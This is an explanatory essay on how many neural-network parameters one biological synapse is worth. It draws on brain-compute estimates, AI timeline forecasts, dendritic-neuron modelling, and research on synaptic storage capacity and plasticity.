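# Is a synapse equivalent to one neural network parameter?

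## What does it mean to equate a synapse with a parameter, and why do AI forecasts depend on it?

A neuron signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon, whose branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, the sending neuron usually releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of that change is the strength of the synapse. When enough increases occur close together in time, the receiving neuron fires its own spike. Synapse strengths change with experience, and much of what a brain learns seems to be stored in those changes.

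Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, borrow the outline of this arrangement. A unit in such a network takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the total through a fixed rule f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. A weight connects two units much as a synapse connects two neurons, and learning consists of changing it. So people comparing a network with a brain tend to use the ratio of the network's parameter count to the brain's synapse count.

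Neurons are easier to count than synapses. *Scale of the Human Brain*, by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, cites a physical count of 0.6 to 1 × 10¹¹ neurons. It extrapolates the number of synapses from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which has roughly 20 billion neurons with about 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total. The neocortex fills about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy, so the whole brain might have 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses, or 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. The popular figure of 7 × 10¹⁴ seems to come from mistakenly multiplying the neocortex's 7,000 synapses per neuron by all the neurons in the brain, most of which are small cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of synapses. Forecasters usually work with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and the top of that range is probably too high for an adult.

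### Storage, computation and learning

Calling a synapse equivalent to a parameter may mean that the strength of a synapse holds about as much information as the stored value of a weight. It may also mean that a computer needs about as much arithmetic to imitate a synapse each time a spike arrives as it does to use a weight once. The strongest version of the claim is that a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses could learn about as much as a brain can.

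The storage capacity of a synapse or a weight does not necessarily reflect what it contributes to the network. A synapse with only a few distinguishable strengths stores little information, yet it might take part in complicated interactions with its neighbours. A weight may take up 16 bits of memory but get most of its usefulness from the first few.

The dispute is over k, the number of artificial parameters needed to match one synapse. Equating a synapse with a parameter sets k = 1. The value would be higher if slow chemical variables inside synapses store information beyond the synapse's current strength, and lower if Geoffrey Hinton is right that language models store more knowledge per connection than brains do. The value of k may also differ for storage, computation and learning. Forecasters mostly need the value for learning, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

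The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with hand-written programs that detect edges. The forum question *Parameter vs Synapse?* later estimated that his figures were too low by a factor of more than a million if one synapse equals one parameter. At the time, the largest trainable models had at most 10 billion parameters, about as many as the retina has synapses.

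### How much the brain computes

The best-known estimate of the brain's computation comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Carlsmith also published a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which lays out the main calculation:

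- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- Each arrival costs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate.

Multiplying the low ends gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10¹⁷. One FLOP fits the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike either arrives or doesn't, and the computer only has to add the synapse's strength to a running total. The range extends to 100 FLOPs to allow for complications. Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's "decision" about whether to fire, which happens to give the same total range across 10¹¹ neurons. His best guess is that learning also fits within that range, though he calls his estimate for learning a significant source of uncertainty.

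Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. Imitating every neuron with its own deep network would take roughly the higher number. He declines to call any of these figures *the* equivalent of the brain. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks it would take to do the job of a steel bridge. One can find a number that is enough, but the steel bridge has no brick count of its own.

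Carlsmith estimates FLOP/s, a rate of computation, rather than the number of parameters a computer would have to store. If every neuron fired twice as often, his total would double, but the brain would have the same number of synapses and synaptic strengths. He deliberately sets memory aside by assuming that the computer has enough of it, though in practice it may not. Eugene Izhikevich, for example, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights in his whole-brain simulation, so his program used extra computation to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

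### From the brain to a training run

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, wanted to know when anyone could afford to *train* an AI with transformative effects, such as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth. She needed a parameter count for this because larger networks need more training data. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started from about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten because she thought the architectures of 2020 were cruder than nature's. That gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of human-speed thinking.

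Cotra then estimated how much computation a typical network does per parameter each second. Networks of the time used about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter on each forward pass (one run from input to output), and she guessed that a human-speed model would make 0.1 to 10 passes per second. Together these give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴.

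That is close to the number of synapses, so the forecast in effect has k near 1. Cotra used the comparison with synapses to support the guess about passes per second, and did not measure how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. If parameters are broadly like synapses, each should be used about as often as a synapse receives a spike. The guess was also based on how fast people read and speak, and on human reaction times. If the networks of 2020 had done ten times as much arithmetic with each parameter, the forecast would have given the same brain a tenth as many parameters.

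The compute needed for training is then the product of the FLOP the model uses per second of thinking, the number of training examples, and the "effective horizon length", which is how many seconds the model thinks before it gets useful feedback. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the compute required was 10³¹ FLOP if feedback comes after about half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ if it comes after about nine hours, and 10³⁸ if it comes after about a year.

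Cotra gave some weight to anchors that also start from the brain's FLOP/s but do not assume roughly one parameter per synapse. One multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP before upward adjustments. Another gives the model about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million, or fewer than one per hundred thousand synapses. Cotra's model combined the anchors with projections of spending, chip prices and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarised the result as a 10% chance that the necessary training would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

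### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI needs. Nobody, for example, uses the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts to forecast how much power the first human-level AI will consume. How much computing power an AI needs depends on what its builders know, which nobody can graph. Because that knowledge mostly accumulates, an estimate based on today's methods will tend to be too high. He did not believe that anyone would reach human-level AI by training a "brain-sized" model of 300 trillion parameters, which is Cotra's central figure.

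Defenders of the forecast reply that it works as a soft upper bound, because once a wasteful but workable route becomes affordable, somebody will probably succeed by that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that the route may not work at all. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to human size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

The bound depended most on that last guess, which was wrong. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), finds that scaling has mostly held and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Yet Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra expected effective compute (raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The choice of anchor mattered much less,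 since dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates.

### What k does to a date

A simplified calculation shows why. The numbers here are illustrative, and the calculation takes for granted that a network needs to match the brain's synapses at the rate k, which is the very thing in dispute. Let the brain have 10¹⁴ synapses, so that the network has N = k × 10¹⁴ parameters. Let it train on D = 20N tokens (pieces of words), a common rule of thumb for spending a training budget well. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two to produce an output and four to work out the corrections. The training compute is then

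C = 6ND = 120N²

| k | Parameters N | C with D = 20N | C with D fixed at 2 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 1 | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10³² FLOP | 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP |

C grows with the square of k if the amount of data increases in proportion to the model's size, but only linearly with k if the amount of data is fixed. The synapse count affects C in the same way, so the tenfold difference between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses changes C as much as a tenfold difference in k. The formula also assumes that the network uses every parameter for every token. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so their storage can grow much faster than their computation.

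The top row is within reach of existing training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If k = 0.01 and this formula fully determines the computation needed, the labs already have enough. At k = 1, they would need about 2,400 times the computation used for Grok 4.

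A hundredfold difference in C takes 2.9 years to close if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the Epoch figure in Alexander's retrospective, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the time falls to 1.7 years. The retrospective's own combined rate of 10.7 times a year gives 1.9 years, and the 3.6 times a year that Cotra expected would have given 3.6 years. So a tenfold mistake about k shifts the date by about two years if data grows with the model, and by about one if it doesn't. The table's full range, from k = 0.01 to k = 10, shifts it by five to six years.

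Those conversions depend on growth that may not last. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that pace and algorithms did not improve, a factor of 100 would take five years. Faster algorithmic progress would instead shorten the estimated times.

### Brain counts in the forecasts of 2026

Current forecasts have largely stopped using brains to estimate how much compute AI will need. The model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still includes the effective compute required for a given level of AI, which Cotra estimated from her anchors. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) instead estimates it from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue.

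Three months later the group moved its dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI researchers good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the present speed-up due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone and extrapolate it in several ways, none of which uses a synapse count. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise starts from the METR estimate, guesses that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster, and derives dates from that guess.

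Measured acceleration of AI R&D is better evidence about the next two years than any synapse count, because it concerns the systems that would do the work. It is also harder for outsiders to check than Carlsmith's multiplication, which anyone can redo. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be read in more than one way. A forecaster who doubts the redacted evidence can still use a synapse count as a rough check on whether training runs are large enough, given some grounds for choosing k.

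## Does computation in dendrites make a synapse worth many parameters?

Counting each synapse as one parameter treats a neuron as a single point, like an artificial unit. But real neurons receive most of their synapses on dendrites, the branches that carry signals towards the cell body, and the effect of a spike arriving there depends on other activity on the same branch. If a point-like artificial unit can't reproduce this dependence, an artificial network may need many weights to reproduce the effect of one synapse.

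Much of this dependence comes from NMDA receptors. Excitatory synapses in the cortex have two main kinds of receptor for the transmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors pass current whenever glutamate arrives. NMDA receptors also need a raised local voltage, because a magnesium ion blocks their channel at the resting voltage. A spike therefore lets in more current if neighbouring synapses have just been active than if it arrives alone. When enough neighbours are active together, the current raises the voltage, which unblocks more NMDA receptors, and the branch produces a local surge called an NMDA spike.

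NMDA currents also last longer than AMPA currents. In a typical simulation, AMPA currents fade with a time constant of 3 milliseconds and NMDA currents with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, so spikes that arrive tens of milliseconds apart can still reinforce each other. Spikes also produce a larger response at the cell body when they reach a row of synapses from the tip of a branch inwards than when they arrive in the opposite order.

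Some dendritic branches can compute the "exclusive or" function, which ordinary artificial units need two layers to compute. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes dendrites that produce a local spike in response to one input but not to two at once, because too much voltage shuts the channels that carry the spike.

### A neuron as a two-layer network

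Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network*, tested how much the branches matter. They took a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex and hippocampus, and fed it widely varied patterns of synaptic input. They then tried to predict its firing rate with two simple networks. One was a point neuron. In the other, each branch first adds up its own inputs and applies a rule g, and the cell body adds up the results:

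y = f(v₁ g(sum of wᵢxᵢ on branch 1) + v₂ g(sum of wᵢxᵢ on branch 2) + …)

According to Carlsmith, the one-layer network explained 82% of the variance and the two-layer network 94%. Adding branches removed two-thirds of the unexplained variance. The two-layer network needs only one extra weight v per branch, and each branch carries many synapses, so k, the number of parameters per synapse, is barely above 1 in this model.

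The gain may be even smaller with realistic input. Carlsmith also lists a 2018 study by Ujfalussy and colleagues, who simulated a pyramidal cell receiving input like that in a living brain. They predicted the cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding the inputs linearly and applying a single nonlinear rule to the total. But Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use energy, so the dendritic ones probably serve some function.

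### Imitating one cell with a deep network

Poirazi and colleagues predicted average firing rates. Predicting each spike to the millisecond is much harder. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) measures how large a network has to be to do it. The paper is also the first chapter of Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

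The study used an existing simulation of a pyramidal cell in layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which included the full shape of its dendrites and a dozen kinds of ion channel. The simulated cell received random spikes through one excitatory and one inhibitory input on each of its 639 dendritic segments, or 1,278 inputs in total. An artificial network trained on more than 200 hours of simulated time to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what the voltage at its cell body would be, given the recent input.

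Beniaguev and colleagues scored the spike predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They counted 0.9910 as good enough, but that doesn't mean the network got 99% of spikes right. The cell fired about once a second, so there were about 1,000 silent milliseconds for every spike. If the network predicted spikes in just 0.1% of those, it would produce as many false alarms as there were real spikes.

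They trained 137 networks of different depths, widths and time windows, 75 of them on the full cell and 62 on a version without NMDA currents. For the full cell, only networks with five to eight layers passed the threshold. The main network had seven layers of 128 channels and used the last 153 milliseconds of input. It scored 0.9911 and explained 94.6% of the variance in voltage. Without NMDA currents, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and a 43-millisecond window scored 0.9913, so most of the need for depth came from the NMDA receptors.

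The networks imitate a simulation that leaves out much of a real cell. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size they found an upper bound, because training may have missed a smaller network and they searched only two kinds of architecture. They suspect the bound is fairly tight.

### Counting weights

The network has seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 hidden units, so popular accounts said that one biological neuron is worth about 1,000 artificial ones. But a synapse corresponds to a weight, and the network has millions of weights. It is a temporal convolutional network, in which each unit combines outputs from the layer below over several consecutive recent time steps, with a separate weight for every input at every step. The number of time steps is called the kernel size.

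Carlsmith assumed a kernel of 35 steps in every layer. The first layer then has 1,278 × 35 × 128 weights, or 5.7 million, and the other six together have 3.4 million. The total is about 9.2 million, or 7,200 per input channel. Running such a network every millisecond for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The extreme figure in his report comes from this calculation.

The kernel length can't be right, because seven layers of 35 steps would reach back 239 milliseconds rather than 153. The seven kernels must average about 23 steps to reach back 153. The first layer had the longest kernel and by far the most inputs, so the network must have at least 6 million weights. Later researchers put the number at around 10 million, so Carlsmith's total is still about right.

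Two controls in the same study suggest that little of this is due to dendrites. In one, the network that imitated the cell without NMDA currents needed 1,278 × 43 × 128 weights, or about 7 million, which is in the same range as the network for the full cell. Imitating the cell with its NMDA receptors required a deeper network but did not clearly increase the number of weights.

For the other, more informative control, Beniaguev and colleagues first tried their method on an "integrate-and-fire" neuron, a standard point neuron whose voltage decays over time. This neuron had 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit and an 80-millisecond window imitated it almost perfectly. That network has 100 × 80 = 8,000 weights, or 80 per synapse. Yet one strength per synapse and a few constants for the whole cell describe the neuron completely. The network uses 80 weights per synapse because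 a convolution stores a separate number for each millisecond of an input's fading effect, although a single decay constant would be enough.

### The same cell with under 10,000 parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2024), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, built a network that has such decay constants. Their model, the ELM neuron, updates itself every millisecond in four steps:

1. Each input keeps a trace s, which jumps when a spike arrives and then fades.
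2. A small network with one hidden layer reads the traces and the current contents of a set of memory units m, and proposes a change to each unit.
3. Each memory unit fades at its own learned rate and adds its share of the proposed change.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs, each with its own weight, within branches and passes only the branch totals to the small network. Spieler and colleagues trained both versions on the data from the 2021 study, along with an LSTM, an older general-purpose network with memory. The table gives the approximate size at which each model reached an AUC of about 0.991.

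| Network | Parameters | Per input channel |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 210 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 41 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 6 |

The two ELM models also predicted the voltage much better than the convolutional network. The supposedly tight upper bound was therefore more than a thousand times too high in parameters, because most of the convolutional network's weights were needed only to make up for an unsuitable architecture.

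The dendrites still matter in the smaller models. Accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer that mixes the inputs. Their model also needed around 20 memory units, far more than simple neuron models have. A layer 5 cell is more complicated than a point neuron, but a few thousand numbers seem to be enough to describe the difference.

Human cells may take more parameters to imitate than rat cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated cells from layers 2 and 3 of human and rat cortex. Convolutional networks 128 units wide imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell at every depth tried. The paper attributes the difference to the human cell's larger dendritic tree and to NMDA currents that rise more steeply with voltage. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* puts the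 total length of dendrite in such cells at 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. A longer tree also has room for more synapses, so a human neuron could be twice as hard to imitate without any change in k.

### Shared weights store little

Even 10 million weights per neuron would not mean that a neuron stores 10 million learned numbers. In the 2021 simulation, every excitatory synapse had the same strength, so the cell had learned nothing. The network's weights describe how the cell's membrane, channels and branches turn input into spikes. Cells of the same type do this in much the same way, so a brain simulation could store one copy of the weights and reuse it for all of them.

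According to Beniaguev's thesis, an animal's brain has several hundred types of neuron. If each type needed its own network of 10 million weights, the networks would have a few billion weights in total, less than one for every ten thousand synapses. Cells of the same type differ in the exact shape of their dendrites, which would add some parameters to that total.

Cells differ most in their synapses. The random input to the simulated cell represented about 10,000 synapses, roughly eight per channel. In a cell that had learned something, these would have different strengths, and the imitating network would need about one extra number for each. It would also need each synapse's location on the tree, because location affects how neighbouring synapses influence it. Specifying one of 639 segments takes about nine bits, which is more than most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength.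 The counterpart of location in an artificial network is its wiring, which determines which unit each weight feeds.

Beniaguev and colleagues make much the same distinction. They propose that a neuron learns mainly by changing the input layer of its equivalent network, while the hidden weights stay fixed. They add that this may not be entirely true. Experiments have found that activity can change the potassium channels of a whole branch ("branch-specific plasticity"), and a neuron can also adjust its overall excitability ("intrinsic plasticity"). Either could alter the hidden weights. But there are far fewer branches than synapses, so one adjustable number for each of the 639 segments would add only about 6% to the count for a cell with 10,000 synapses.

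### Computation is a different matter

Sharing weights saves memory but not arithmetic, because the computer still has to run the network separately for each cell. With dendrites, k could therefore stay near 1 for storage but be far higher for computation.

Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, with an argument against a large increase in computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear rule takes 10. A point neuron then needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are split equally among ten branches, each branch needs 100 + 10 FLOP, and the cell body needs 10 to add up the branches and 10 for its own rule, for a total of 1,120 FLOP. The neuron can now do more interesting things with only 11% more FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branch points than inputs, so the total can rise at most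 about 11-fold.

The argument works only if signals flow through the tree in one direction. Spikes that travel back into the dendrites complicate it, and one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted was sceptical. It also assumes that both neurons process all their inputs at every step, whereas Carlsmith's main estimate counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each synapse receives one spike per second, 1,000 synapses together receive about one per millisecond, which requires about 1 FLOP. If 100 branches have to update every millisecond even without input, they add at least 100 FLOP per millisecond, raising the total a hundredfold or more. A more efficient program might update a branch only when its input changes, but nobody has shown how much computation that would avoid.

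Branch-ELM gives a rough estimate of the computation needed without such savings. If each of its 8,000 parameters requires one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, a neuron needs 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. The 20 billion neurons of the neocortex would then need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is a few times higher than the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and thousands of times lower than the figure he derived from the convolutional network. The brain's other neurons are mostly small and should need much less.

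### Hard to predict doesn't mean powerful

All these figures measure what it takes to predict a neuron's behavior. They would determine k only if the brain used everything that is hard to predict about its neurons, which is doubtful. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer can.

Commenters on a forum post by St Jules (2021), *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, took this argument further. One noted that a realistic model of a transistor has 22 parameters, although a computer chip uses the transistor only as a switch. Geoffrey Irving objected that nobody had tested how many biological neurons it takes to imitate one artificial unit. If that also takes many, he argued, the two are merely different. He added that one large network imitating many neurons together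 might need less overhead per neuron, since errors and details that matter for a single cell may not matter for a circuit. St Jules began with a factor of up to 1,000 and ended with 10 as a reasonable guess.

A better test is to train a model shaped like a dendritic tree and see what it can learn. Jones and Kording did this in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (2020), using images that included MNIST's handwritten digits. In their model, each branch point combines two inputs, applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next branch point, until one output remains. The model had to tell apart the two classes that a linear classifier confused most, which for MNIST were 3 and 5.

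The linear classifier, which represents a point neuron, classified 87.5% of the images correctly. A single tree with 2,047 parameters got 92.2%, and an ordinary two-layer network of almost the same size got 95.5%. Real axons often make several synapses on the same neuron, so Jones and Kording also modeled a cell with 32 copies of the tree, each receiving the whole image. It reached 96.4%, against 97.0% for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, about 65,500. Results on six other image collections varied, but the 32-tree cell usually came close to the ordinary network of the same size.

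A dendritic tree can evidently learn things that a point neuron can't, but on most of these tasks the modelled tree did no better than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. The model has about two adjustable numbers per synapse, because the connections between branch points are also trainable, so k would be about 2 even if a real neuron could learn this way. Real neurons probably have less freedom. An axon makes about four synapses on each target cell, according to the figure the paper cites, rather than the model's 32, and no one has shown that a neuron can tune every branch point. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could learn to classify digits.

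Some more recent results favour dendrites. In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) built networks from branched units, with each branch receiving only part of the input. These networks matched or beat ordinary networks with many more trainable parameters on several image-classification tasks. If that held at scale, a synapse on a dendrite would be worth more than one ordinary weight. But the tasks were small, and the ordinary networks were fully connected. Convolutional image networks also save parameters by restricting each unit's input, even though they have no dendrites.

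Dendrites might also help a brain learn, which none of these imitation experiments measures. Petrovici (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, argues that separate compartments let a neuron carry several signals at once, so that a synapse has local access to an error signal and to the activity of the two cells it joins. Models of this kind can approximate gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks. That would make the brain's learning rule more like the artificial one, but it would not itself raise k, because each synapse would have no more to store.

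## Do plasticity, neuromodulators and glia add to what a synapse stores?

How much information a synapse's strength can hold depends on how many levels the brain can reliably set it to. Researchers can estimate that number from the size of spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form, because stronger synapses sit on larger spines. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed every synapse in a block of rat hippocampus about 6 micrometres across and looked for pairs of synapses made by one axon on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair receive the same spikes and share the activity of the same branch, so they should end up the same size if experience sets their strength.

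Spines that shared both an axon and a dendrite had almost exactly the same volume. Across 17 such pairs, including seven from two other rats, the typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a pair's two volumes divided by their mean) was 8.3%, compared with 39% for spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites.

The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a conventional threshold. Each size then has to be about 1.17 times the one below it, which gives

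log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes

and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits. A threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. A synapse needs time to reach this precision, because many spikes fail to release any transmitter. If a spike succeeds with probability p, averaging the failures down to 8.3% takes (1 − p)/(p × 0.083²) spikes. At one spike per second, that is over 2 minutes if p is 0.5 and 22 minutes if p is 0.1.

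The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) describes a follow-up by several of the same researchers, who used information theory instead of a detection threshold. They found 24 size categories and 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. Since 24 equally common sizes would carry 4.58 bits, synapses seem to be spread fairly evenly across the sizes.

These figures count synapse sizes that an observer could distinguish with a microscope. A brain has to use the spikes of its neurons to recover what it has learned, and it may recover much less. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* therefore treats the logarithm of the number of states as only an upper bound on what a network can store and retrieve. Estimates of bits per synapse differ partly because some count states and others count retrievable memories. The two counts differ for the matched pairs, for example, because two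 synapses that always settle at the same size store one number between them, so crediting each with 4.7 bits counts the same information twice.

A synapse's strength also drifts as its number of receptors fluctuates. According to *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, this can erase what the strength encodes unless the cell uses energy to counteract it. The strength alone gives no reason to set k above 1.

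### Changes on different timescales

For k to be higher, a synapse would have to hold other numbers besides its strength. Short-term plasticity changes the strength for hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. During a burst of spikes, synapses that rarely release transmitter tend to strengthen, while those that release it readily tend to weaken. These changes fade, so they resemble the temporary values in a running network more than its parameters. How a synapse reacts to a burst could count as a second lasting number, but it depends largely on the release probability, which is closely correlated with the synapse's size.

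Long-term plasticity lasts from minutes to years and is usually compared to training a weight. Synapses also appear and disappear. Carlsmith cites measurements showing that adult mice lost and gained 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines over two weeks.

How easily a synapse changes strength can itself change, which neuroscientists call metaplasticity. For example, after strengthening many times in a row, a synapse becomes harder to weaken. This suggests that a synapse stores some information about its past that can't be inferred from its current strength.

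### A synapse with hidden variables

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, worked out how such a record might be useful. A brain never stops learning, and each new memory partly overwrites the old ones. If synapses have only two strengths and change easily, the number of memories that N synapses can keep grows only with log N. If they rarely change, the number grows with √N, but each memory leaves a very faint trace.

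Their solution gives each synapse a chain of m variables, u₁ to uₘ, where u₁ is the strength and the others are hidden. Each variable moves towards its neighbours:

Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁,ₖ(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ,ₖ₊₁(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

For u₁, changes from experience replace the first term. The last variable leaks slowly towards zero. Benna and Fusi compare the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes, in which uₖ is the level of liquid, Cₖ the area of the beaker and g the width of a tube. The beakers double in area and the tubes halve in width at each step along the row, so each variable changes about four times more slowly than the one before.

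Strengthening the synapse pours liquid into the first beaker, and some of it spreads down the row. Later changes greatly alter the level in the first beaker but hardly affect the large ones. Liquid then flows back from the large beakers and moves the strength back towards its older level.

The trace of a memory fades in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of memories stored since. If traces faded more slowly, old memories would accumulate and synaptic strengths would grow without limit. A new memory is initially about √N times as strong as the noise, because N synapses record it together. After t more memories the ratio is about √N/√t, which falls to 1 when t = N. In the best earlier models the trace faded as 1/t, so the ratio was √N/t and a memory lasted only until t = √N. With 10¹⁴ synapses, a memory therefore lasts almost 10⁷ times as long as in those models.

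The longest timescale of a chain of m variables is about 2^(2m+1) memories. Twelve variables are enough for 34 million memories, or 64 years at one per minute. The slow variables don't need to be precise. The model performed almost as well when the number of levels per variable fell steadily along the chain, to two for the slowest. If the levels fall evenly from 35 to 2, the twelve variables together can hold at most 46 bits, and the synapse's strength accounts for about 5 of them.

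The hidden variables raise k for learning, but they don't justify a k of around 10 for storing what the brain already knows. Benna and Fusi calculate the memory signal from the strengths alone. Whatever the network can recall at a given moment is in u₁, and the hidden variables protect it from being overwritten later. A copy of a brain that had to use its knowledge but never learn anything new could work without the hidden variables.

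Even for learning, an artificial weight may not need a chain. Fusi (2021) says in *Memory capacity of neural network models* that complexity matters when synapses can change only with limited precision. Benna and Fusi note that a simple synapse with a range of about √N values, where N is the number of synapses, would also work, though they consider this unrealistic in biology. A computer can store such a range. √N is 100 for the 10,000 synapses on one neuron and 10 million for 10¹⁴ synapses, which fits in a 32-bit number.

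The number of variables in a real synapse is uncertain. Benna and Fusi cite modelling work in which at least three were needed to reproduce experiments. They also suggest that the fast variables may be in synapses of the hippocampus and some slow ones in the cortex. In that case, the usual synapse count already includes those slow variables. Benna and Fusi's capacity figures assume random, unrelated memories and an observer who can read every synapse, whereas a neuron can read only the synapses on its own dendrites.

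### Hidden variables in artificial networks

Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, tested the chain in artificial networks, which tend to lose an old skill when they train on a new one. They gave every parameter 30 variables and trained the network on two simple games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit, switching between them every 20,000 episodes. Ordinary networks learned to balance the pole at first, but after training on the catching game they relearned it with great difficulty or not at all, whatever the learning rate. The network with chains relearned it quickly every time.

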